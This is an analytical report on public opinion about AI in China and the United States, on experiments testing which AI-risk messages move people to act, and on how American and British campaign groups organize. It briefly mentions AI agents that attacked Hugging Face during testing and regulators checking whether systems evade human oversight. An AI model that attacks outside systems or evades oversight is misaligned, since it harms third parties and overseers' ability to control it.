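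The students ranked misaligned AI last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. This result isn't unique to China, since American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked them a nearly identical question. When the students chose the most worrying risk from a list of risks posed by AI, surveillance and loss of privacy got the most first choices (27%), and existential risk got the second most.

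About 61% of the students disagreed with the statement that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26% agreed. Because respondents tend to agree with statements, the majority who disagreed is fairly strong evidence that these students doubted it. But a student who thinks AI will be dangerous with or without cooperation would also disagree, so the result doesn't show that 61% favored working with the United States.

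The 85% support for regulation is weaker evidence, because agreeing was both the easy answer and the government's own position. The survey also didn't measure how many students think the government should regulate other technologies, which would have been a useful comparison.

None of these figures represents the Chinese public as a whole. The students were young, highly educated and living in Beijing, and many will have careers that benefit from AI. They also chose to answer a survey on a campus forum. A 55-year-old truck driver in Henan may see AI very differently. The survey helps show what part of a future elite thought in the spring of 2024, and China Brief explicitly warns against extrapolating further.

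### Why Chinese respondents are so optimistic

Vivian Wang reported in The New York Times that driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities, medical chatbots help patients avoid hospital lines, and most of the leading Chinese models are free. Bai Guo, a business professor in Shanghai, told Wang that people find these things useful and interesting, while dangers such as unemployment still feel remote. This fits the Melbourne survey, in which 82% of Chinese respondents had experienced or observed benefits from AI.

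Official messaging tends to have the same effect. In its "AI+" plan of August 2025, the government aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and promises "higher-quality, beautiful lives". Wang also reports that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. Independent labor unions, which have been among AI's loudest critics in the West, are illegal in China.

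An experiment in the Tsinghua survey suggests how much such coverage can matter. The Center for International Security and Strategy had some respondents read news about trade between China and the United States before they rated the United States out of 100. The average rating was 35 among those who read negative reports, 50 among those who read neutral reports, and 41 among those who read nothing. The news was not about AI, and the effect may have been brief. But a few articles made a difference of as much as 15 points, and Chinese readers get years of mostly favorable news about AI.

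Trust in the state may also affect how people see AI risk. Some Chinese parents told Wang that they let their children use AI toys because the government would not permit anything harmful. Across the 47 countries in the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.67) between thinking that AI rules are adequate and trusting AI. The causation could also run the other way, because people who like a technology may see no need for stricter rules.

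Chinese censorship or Chinese history alone probably can't fully explain these answers, because people in many other countries answer much as the Chinese do. In the Melbourne survey, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Indians and Nigerians were slightly more satisfied with existing safeguards than the Chinese were, and in the Ipsos data Indonesians were about as excited as the Chinese. These countries have very different governments, but many of them have grown fast within living memory. Wang quotes a technology writer, Afra Wang, who makes this point about China. Her grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock, and now delivery drones fly over her apartment. To someone with that history, AI looks like a continuation of the progress they have already seen.

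### Fear of missing the last bus

Zilan Qian argues in Asterisk that much of the apparent enthusiasm is fear. Qian begins with the late 1990s, when the government exposed state enterprises to market competition under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". More than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. In the Tiexi district of Shenyang, an industrial city in the northeast, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. Most of them lost more than a wage, because the work unit had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare.

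Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Seeing some people get rich while others went broke, many concluded that the unemployed were lazy or unskilled. Officials described the restructuring as inevitable. Relief funds were too small, and officials sometimes pocketed the money. According to Qian, people learned that nobody could stop such a change and that the only safe response was to adapt before everyone else did.

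The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this a "last bus" mentality. The last bus was once English, and later coding. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. In March 2026 the last bus was OpenClaw, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer. *Americans are busy getting angry and throwing a fit about AI* (Chan, 2026) describes about 50 people waiting outside a company's headquarters in Beijing for help installing an AI assistant, a scene repeated for days. People may have come because they could see the benefits, or because they were terrified of being left behind. Qian notes that they kept coming even as the government warned about the software's security risks.

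Qian's complaint about the polls follows from this. A person who considers AI inevitable and adapts to it may sincerely agree that it has more benefits than drawbacks and that they trust and accept it. They may also mean that AI is good for the country, as many Chinese people now say of the 1990s layoffs, without expecting to benefit personally. On the usual questions, these people score the same as enthusiasts.

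This is a good objection to the headline figures, but it doesn't explain all the data. Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately, and China scored high on excitement but below the global average on nervousness. If fear were the main cause of the excitement, nervousness should be higher, unless people were hiding it. A better test would compare the northeast with the Pearl River Delta, or people who remember the layoffs with people who don't. Qian argues that the mentality has since spread across regions and classes, which would make the theory harder to test.

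Surveys about work give Qian more support. The Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing surveyed about 11,800 working professionals in 2025, and 85.5% said AI might cost them their jobs within three years, according to The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026). That figure includes people who think losing their job is only possible, and professionals are not typical workers, but it still suggests unease. It also seems to conflict with the Ipsos data, in which Chinese respondents were among the more hopeful about AI's effect on jobs. Both results could be right if people expect AI to improve work for those who keep their jobs.

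Other signs of worry are indirect. Lawfare cites a 2025 central bank survey in which sentiment about employment was at a record low, though weak hiring and the property slump could explain that even if AI had no effect. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes growing "AI anxiety" visible in Chinese search data. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan writes that officials have started to take the public's fear of job losses seriously.

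### Guarded answers and skewed samples

Chinese respondents may give pollsters the answer that seems safe. The students in Beijing had to submit their IDs for the messaging app WeChat to get paid, and China Brief acknowledges that fear of the security services was difficult to control for. Expressing pessimism can also be risky. A 2025 New York Times headline reads *China punishes 'excessively pessimistic' social media users*. However, those same students named surveillance as the most worrying risk of AI, which suggests they were not too frightened to answer frankly.

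The samples lean toward people who are comfortable online. Stanford HAI warns that the Melbourne survey, because it was conducted online, can overrepresent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies, which in the study include China. These people are also the most likely to use AI and like it. The differences between countries remained after adjusting for age and education, but this adjustment has the same limits as weighting an American web panel.

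Chinese rules also require foreign pollsters to work through licensed domestic firms, and social surveys need official approval in advance. Questions that might embarrass the government are therefore less likely to be asked.

Researchers can get around some of the self-censorship with a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without asking anyone to admit it. Suppose a team wants to know how many people think the government is doing too little to control AI. It randomly divides 1,000 people into two groups of 500. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I drink tea every day". The other group reads the same four plus "The government is doing too little to control AI". Everyone reports how many of the statements they agree with, but not which ones.

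If the group with four statements averages 2.10 and the group with five averages 2.45, the extra statement must account for the difference:

2.45 − 2.10 = 0.35

So about 35% of people agree with the sensitive statement. The team can't tell which people agree, because an answer of "three" could refer to any three statements on the list. If only 15% agree when the team asks directly, roughly 20% of people are hiding their view.

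This method gives less precise estimates than a direct question. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 1 in individual answers, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 12 percentage points. Cutting it to 3 points would take about 17,000 respondents in total. The method also fails to protect anyone to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one does. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

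List experiments in China suggest that people conceal a lot about politics. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four of them in an online survey. Support for the regime was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher when they asked directly than in the list experiments. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but between 50% and 70% did in list experiments. They consider the list estimates an upper limit, because some respondents may not trust the list either.

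It is unclear whether anyone has run a list experiment on AI in China. The Melbourne, Ipsos, Tsinghua and student surveys all asked their AI questions directly, so they can't show how much worry people conceal, but the political experiments allow a rough check. If Chinese respondents hide doubts about AI as often as they hide doubts about the party, subtracting 26 points from the 69% who said benefits outweigh risks leaves 43%, still above the American 35%. That assumption seems pessimistic, since complaining about a chatbot is safer than opposing the government. The same subtraction would leave the Ipsos figure at about 60%, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. Self-censorship could account for much of the gap between the two countries, but probably not all of it.

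### Which comparisons with the United States are sound

The safest comparisons ask people in both countries the same question, in the same survey, at the same time. In these comparisons, Chinese respondents are more favorable toward AI products than Americans and much more satisfied with existing safeguards. People in China probably are more positive on both points, but the size of the gap is unreliable because guarded answers and online samples both tend to make China look more optimistic than it is.

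Majorities in both countries also say that AI needs regulation. The share is slightly higher in the United States, but the difference means little because people who say regulation is needed may want new rules or may approve of existing ones, and China had more rules when the survey took place. Confidence in government can be compared only roughly. Gillespie and colleagues found that most Chinese respondents had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest, while half or more of Americans had little. Some of that difference may be due to Chinese respondents' caution about criticizing their government.

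Comparisons of views on catastrophic risk are much weaker. About 30% of respondents in the Tsinghua survey saw uncontrolled AI as a high threat, and 33% of Americans in the ABC News poll of October 2026 saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. These figures are hard to compare because one question was about threats to China and the other about the end of humanity, the answer scales differed, and the surveys were more than a year apart. The student survey is no better, because it compares undergraduates and graduate students at elite universities with American adults of all ages and education levels.

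Chinese surveys also have no equivalent of the question that asks American voters which issues will decide their vote, so nobody can say whether AI matters more to the public in one country than in the other. The Chinese surveys all date from 2025 or earlier. Since then, Chinese technology companies have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI, according to PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced*. Comparing Chinese opinion with American opinion from late 2026 would require a Chinese survey from the same months.

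## Which messages about AI risk move people

Most Americans are already concerned about AI, so campaigners who want new rules mainly need to turn that concern into action. They disagree about whether to lead with human extinction or with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs and danger to children. Those who would lead with visible harms think extinction is too remote and strange to get people to a town hall. Those who would lead with extinction reply that it is what they want governments to prevent, and that people angry about layoffs will ask for something else.

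Some of the disagreement is about goals. In AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, activists argue that people should see AI as something that affects their material lives, not as "this abstract tech thing over there." For them, everyday harms are the problem to solve. Trippenbach and colleagues want to talk about everyday harms because they hope the resulting rules will also reduce catastrophic risk. Evidence that a message about jobs moves people to act would satisfy the activists, but Trippenbach and colleagues would also need evidence that the resulting rules reduce catastrophic risk.

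### The Seismic study

Trippenbach and colleagues also ran the best-known test of the two approaches, usually called the Seismic study after the foundation where two of them work. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly picked messages and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

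Maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) is a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst item from small sets. If people rate 18 messages one at a time, many will give nearly everything a high score. MaxDiff forces them to choose, and picking the best and worst of four messages is much easier than ranking all 18.

The method also gets a lot of data out of a modest sample. The 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions each, with four messages per question, so the average message appeared about 3,543 times:

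1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,543

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. The counts below are invented to show how this works.

| Invented message | Appearances | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI could take your job" | 3,543 | 1,240 | 531 | +0.20 |
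| "AI could help terrorists build a weapon" | 3,543 | 886 | 886 | 0 |
| "AI could end the human race" | 3,543 | 600 | 1,309 | −0.20 |

A score of +1 would mean that people picked the message as best every time they saw it, and −1 that they always picked it as worst.

In the real study, messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did very well, and their scores were more consistent than those on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst more often than as best, and existential risk came last. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the mental health average. Without it, that theme scored about zero.

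In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 65 and over responded most to messages about jobs and children, while those aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality. Messages about weapons worked mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

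Weapons of mass destruction are also a catastrophic risk, and this theme beat both inequality and mental health. So the study is evidence against leading with extinction, but not against talking about catastrophe in general. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports a similar pattern in a survey that asked Australians to pick their top three AI priorities for the government. "Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" came first, while preventing human extinction came lower.

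### Why a ranking can't show that a message works

MaxDiff scores average zero across all the messages because respondents pick one best and one worst message in every question. The scores therefore measure how the 18 messages and their themes compare with each other, but not whether any of them would get people to contact their representative.

If 12 of every 100 people signed a petition after reading about jobs and 11 of every 100 signed after reading about extinction, the two messages would be almost equally useful to a campaigner. But if most people found the jobs message slightly more compelling, they would pick it over the extinction message, which would then score far lower.

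The study also lacked a comparison group that saw no messages, so it can't show that even the jobs messages made anyone more likely to act. Respondents were predicting their own behavior, which people tend to do badly. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. This resembles the "last bus" mentality in China, and it's a serious problem for a campaign built on jobs.

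A message can also change people's minds without changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people talked with an AI system about causes such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. In the first of two studies, the conversations made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the effects on support for a petition and on signing it were uncorrelated. How much people learned was strongly associated with changes in their attitudes, but not with whether they signed. The studies tested conversations rather than slogans, and neither was about AI risk. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that the most convincing message will get the most signatures.

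### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why people don't respond to warnings of extinction: they avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience to connect with the danger. All three come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

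The explanation about death has the weakest support. It comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, so they push the reminders away and cling to what they already believe. The theory has a large literature, but 21 laboratories failed to reproduce one of its classic effects in a project called Many Labs 4. Nuclear war also fits the theory poorly. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, as a success in mobilizing the public. They explain that audiences then had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. That may be right, but it suggests that the real obstacle is the lack of a personal reference, and that people can face the thought of mass death when it seems real to them.

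Psychologists have much better evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, but most people guess far too low, including educated people who know about the bias. This bias probably makes a forecast of superintelligence within a few years seem absurd, but it should also make people underestimate how soon AI could do their own jobs, and messages about jobs did best. So it can't explain much of the gap between the two themes.

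The lack of a personal reference is the explanation that best fits the results. People reliably remember information better when they relate it to themselves, though that finding is about memory, not politics. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. They warn that search data are volatile. Their own results also complicate the explanation, because people without children ranked the messages about children second. It seems that people need to be able to picture the harm, but it doesn't have to threaten them personally.

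A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely or can wait. After finding that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, researchers asked those who disagreed why. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common answer was that other problems deserved priority, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Some of them may have been avoiding an unpleasant thought without knowing it. Campaigners need to know which explanation is right, because a gentler message would help if people can't bear to think about extinction, but people who don't believe in it need evidence.

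### When a real incident replaced the warnings

The opinion research firm Engagious incidentally tested how people respond to evidence when it ran dial tests on AI messages. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, one on July 28 and 29 and the other on August 13 and 20, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

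The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. After details of the Hugging Face break-in came out, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in for the second round. People who had dismissed the catastrophic risks as fearmongering now found them plausible, and many were horrified.

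Most participants had not heard of the break-in before, which may help explain why national polls barely moved over the summer of 2026.

Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then describing the break-in, raising future catastrophes, and ending with specific regulations. The last step seems to matter for conservatives, who disliked the idea of "more regulation" but grudgingly accepted particular measures, such as government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch". Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm.

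The improvement between rounds is suggestive, but focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other things at the same time. It acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. A controlled experiment would randomly assign people to scripts that were identical except for the break-in.

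Engagious also found that people supported the proposed regulations in the first round whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that campaigners can win support for safety rules without persuading anyone that AI might kill everyone. But most Americans already support such rules, and campaigners still need to persuade them to act.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out other concerns

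Critics of the extinction message have long argued that it does harm by distracting people from current problems. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* responds to this demand at length. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

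Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. Others saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep them consistent.

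The table shows how answers in the existential-threat group differed from those in the control group. "First test" means February for the two rows about capability and May for the others.

| What people rated | First test | June repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| How serious immediate harms would be (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |
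| How likely immediate harms are (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |

*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 people moving up one step on the five-point scale, which is a fair amount for five headlines. But when Hoes and Gilardi measured the same belief on a ten-point scale in June, the increase was 0.31 and no longer significant after correction, so the effect is probably real but modest.

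Only one result suggests that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about existential threats expected immediate harms to be less serious, by 0.42 points out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The evidence therefore suggests that worrying about one kind of harm doesn't reduce worry about the other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay from the extinction side of the debate, treats this as the general rule, and Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

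Critics can still argue that the distraction happens among officials, who have limited time, and funders, who have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments tested ordinary readers, so they can't show where regulators direct their attention.

The control group rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm, but rated its impact, if it happened, as about the same. Anyone who seriously pictured the end of humanity would rate it as worse than biased software, so many respondents probably weren't taking the words literally. This again suggests that they doubted the risk more than they feared it.

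### Longer articles, a public talk and a petition

Reading longer texts about catastrophe does change some opinions. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans packets of articles about AI between January and May 2026 and surveyed them before and after reading. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects opinions, and found that it made little or no difference. They also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms.

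These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if that opinion had changed than if it had not. They also lost confidence in safety testing, where the same ratio was about 37. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is the central worry of most people who warn about extinction. The loss of confidence in testing could be a problem for campaigners, since independent testing is one of their most common demands. Someone who concludes that tests don't work may want a ban or give up on regulation altogether.

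A live event seems to have moved people who were new to the subject. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of about 180 attendees completed surveys before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed mostly unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose by only 6 points, because most people didn't change their answer.

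Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. But people who attend an evening lecture with that title are hardly typical. There was also no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two researchers. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the talk they had just heard, even though the survey was anonymous.

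Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, on Manifund, it planned to test eight conditions and to record whether people signed a petition or joined a campaign group. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the results of the trial, from March 2026. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then scored how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. (These are index scores, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act.)

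This is the best evidence against leading with extinction, because the lab compared separate groups of readers instead of asking people to choose between messages. It gives less support to leading with jobs, which came well behind the environment. The Seismic study didn't include the environment as a theme. The environment's lead over jobs fits American opinion on data centers, where people can object to a particular building and its water supply. Fear alone doesn't explain the order, because the lab also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat but not the most likely to make people act, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

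More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines people who read about different harms. If the lab kept to eight groups, each had about 430 people, and the margin of error on the difference in signing rates between two groups would be about 6 percentage points. A trial of that size could detect a large advantage for one message but not a small one.

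There is little research on who should deliver the message. In an online experiment on AI's environmental effects, Brodeur found that negative messages raised support for regulation, and that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for beneficial uses of AI. *Messages, frames and messengers*, by a nonprofit communications worker, suggests training doctors, religious leaders and other trusted people to talk about AI, as climate campaigners have done. This sounds sensible, especially after the executives failed to convince conservatives, but it still needs to be tested.

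None of these tests followed people for weeks or months, so nobody knows how long the effects last. There also seems to be no published experiment on AI-risk messages in China. The American and British results may not carry over, because Chinese respondents are much happier with existing safeguards, and because people who respond to the threat of unemployment by learning to use AI may react to a frightening message about jobs in the same way. An experiment in China would be feasible, at least on everyday harms, since researchers at Tsinghua have already shown that a few news articles can shift Chinese opinion of the United States.

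### The case for naming extinction

People who talk openly about extinction can reasonably respond to the message tests by arguing that the most popular message may not lead to the right law. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins with the risk of extinction and asks the British government for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 members of the British Parliament have endorsed it. A politician risks little by signing a statement, and members of Parliament are not representative of the public. But a campaign that needs to persuade only a few hundred legislators can use a message that would fail with the wider public.

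This approach is also more honest for campaigners whose main fear is extinction. If they talk only about chatbots and layoffs, they are hiding the reason for their campaign, and opponents will point this out. People are also unlikely to start believing in a danger that nobody mentions. The Hoes and Gilardi experiments support talking openly about extinction, because headlines about it raised belief in the danger without consistently reducing concern about other harms.

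The most important argument is that the choice of message can affect which policies the public demands. Worry about jobs could produce money for retraining, longer notice of layoffs or a tax on automation. A government could adopt all of these while companies went on building systems that nobody can control. Worry about children could lead only to age limits for chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns may get no further than symbolic measures such as parental controls, which calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with larger dangers.

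They hope instead for rules that serve both purposes, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public anger over the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, helped produce a law that covers far more than the content she had seen. The essay concedes that there is no proof that laws prompted by narrow harms would expand in the same way to cover the most advanced AI.

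How likely a policy aimed at one AI harm is to help later with catastrophic risk depends on the harm. A regulator that checks whether chatbots encourage self-harm has inspectors and legal access to companies. It could later check whether a system evades human oversight, though it would need different tests and experts. It's harder to see how a job retraining program could develop into something similar. Jobs were the most effective theme in the Seismic study, but they may have the weakest connection to catastrophic risk. Rules about release also don't address systems that cause problems during testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

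Some people who worry about catastrophic risk don't want a mass movement with either message. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, warns that safety advocates can't control the forces they are mobilizing. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* gives the example of the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency that was supposed to protect Americans from the railroads but may have helped them suppress competition. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht about a movement devoted narrowly to AI safety. But a broad coalition of parents, workers and neighbors of data centers would presumably be even harder to steer toward rules for superintelligence.

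### What to say first

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a campaign can start with one subject and move on to the other. The results from the United States and Britain are fairly strong evidence against opening with extinction when addressing the general public. They don't show that campaigners should leave it out, and no experiment has found that mentioning it later drives people away. Engagious recommends starting with current harms, then describing a real incident, then turning to future catastrophe. That order is probably the best guess for now, though it rests on a few focus groups.

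An experiment could test that guess. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about everyday harms alone, extinction alone, or everyday harms followed by extinction, with a fourth group that reads nothing. Everyone would get the chance to write to a representative in support of a specific measure against catastrophic risk, such as outside testing of the most powerful systems, right after reading and again three months later. To reliably detect a rise from 10% to 12% in the share who write, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group, or roughly 15,000 in all. That is larger than any of the experiments so far, but it would cost far less than a national advertising campaign built on the wrong message.

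## How American campaign groups organize public concern

American campaign groups mainly ask worried people to attend a protest, write to a legislator, support a declaration, or send a letter the group has written. These actions take very different amounts of effort, and officials notice some far more than others. Most figures on what the actions achieve come from the groups themselves, which have an interest in looking effective.

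### Protests and local chapters

PauseAI wants governments to halt work on the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. It started in the Netherlands in 2023 and has a separate American branch. Supporters join a local chapter, hand out leaflets, call their representatives and attend protests, which the group keeps legal. Officials may see a protest in person, but they are more likely to see a news story about it.

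Protests have drawn small crowds so far. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for Stop the AI Race, where Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI's American branch, spoke. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put turnout between a few dozen and a couple hundred and described the crowd as mostly men and nearly all white. Women worry about AI more than men do, so the protesters weren't very representative of the people who worry most.

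Local chapters may matter more than large crowds, because ten people can reasonably ask to meet a representative's staff together only if they all live in that representative's district.

### Briefings and letters

ControlAI's staff brief legislators in person about extinction risk and ask for their public support. Its online tools help constituents write to their legislators. According to ControlAI (2026), more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used the tools to send over 160,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2026. That is about five messages per person, partly because each American has a representative and two senators.

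By August 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries, by its own count. Its *Superintelligent AI* lists over 125 supporters among British lawmakers and over 30 among Canadian lawmakers, but gives no number for American lawmakers. In its first nine months or so in the United States, ControlAI used the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff to brief 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices.

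*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) is the source of those American staffing figures and the most detailed assessment of the group's work. It isn't independent, because its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclose this conflict of interest. They report that about 48.5% of British politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed its statement after a meeting. Briefings won most of the 125 signatures. British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, which by themselves won an estimated 5 to 10.

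The British success rate may not carry over to Congress. The British statement is limited to regulation that the government had already promised, while in Washington ControlAI argues for a global prohibition on superintelligence.

Letters can achieve more in large numbers. The same assessment describes the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in Britain in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their members of Parliament, 412 members signed a supporting motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Greenpeace's 2023 campaign was less encouraging. Volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors and the campaign collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but candidates received only 10,315 emails.

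ControlAI now wants more local pressure in the United States. Amadori, who works at ControlAI, has invited people to join or lead volunteer groups that will raise awareness and meet their federal representatives.

### Alliances

More than 40 organizations have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America, but also the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed it too. Individuals can add their names, but officials are more likely to notice the organizations. A legislator who has never heard of PauseAI knows the teachers' union, which has about 1.8 million members. However, those members didn't each endorse the declaration, and many have probably never heard of it.

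The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a more formal alliance that came later, has more than 50 member organizations on four continents. Its founders include Frank McCourt of Project Liberty and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and the philanthropic group Omidyar has a seat on its steering committee. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, help design safer AI systems and develop messages "proven to move people from concern to action", though there is still little published evidence that such messages work. Professionals would do most of this work, and ordinary visitors to the coalition's website can do little except subscribe to its newsletter.

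### Petitions from established groups

Food & Water Watch, which usually campaigns on food, water and climate, already had a large list of supporters when it took up AI. Visitors to its *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* petition page enter their name, address and email, and the page sends members of Congress a prewritten letter supporting Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill of the same name. Visitors can also agree to receive emails and texts about other campaigns, so the petition expands the group's list.

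The letter warns of both extinction and "dirty AI data centers" that ruin communities. It also describes a ban on systems that match human cognitive performance, which many people would call AGI rather than superintelligence. According to the page, Sanders and Casar have introduced the bill, but the letter describes it as "to be introduced soon". The letter also misspells Anthropic twice. Staff who receive hundreds of identical copies will know that each one took little effort to send.

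Phone calls take more effort. 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* asks people to phone Congress, though AI regulation was one of 52 issues on the 5 Calls site.

Individuals can also start letters through Resistbot, a service that delivers messages to officials. A woman named Mariah wrote Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!* on September 10, 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. By her account, Coxon's post got more than 70 million views. Her letter had 233 signers at one count. The same people could also sign other petitions, so the ratio of signers to views isn't a true success rate, but it does show that far more people can see a warning than act on it.

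### From a video to a legislator

A ControlAI campaign often starts with a video. By January 2026 the group had worked with online creators on 14 videos, and the creators' channels had more than 20 million subscribers in total. Some viewers follow a link and give an email address. The group later emails to ask them to write to Congress, and some do. Congressional staff usually log each message by subject and position, and the legislator may hear only the totals.

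ControlAI has not published the share of people who continue at each step, so all the rates below are invented except the rate for opening an email. VoterVoice, which sells software for such campaigns to more than 2,000 organizations, reports that people opened 39.2% of advocacy emails in 2024.

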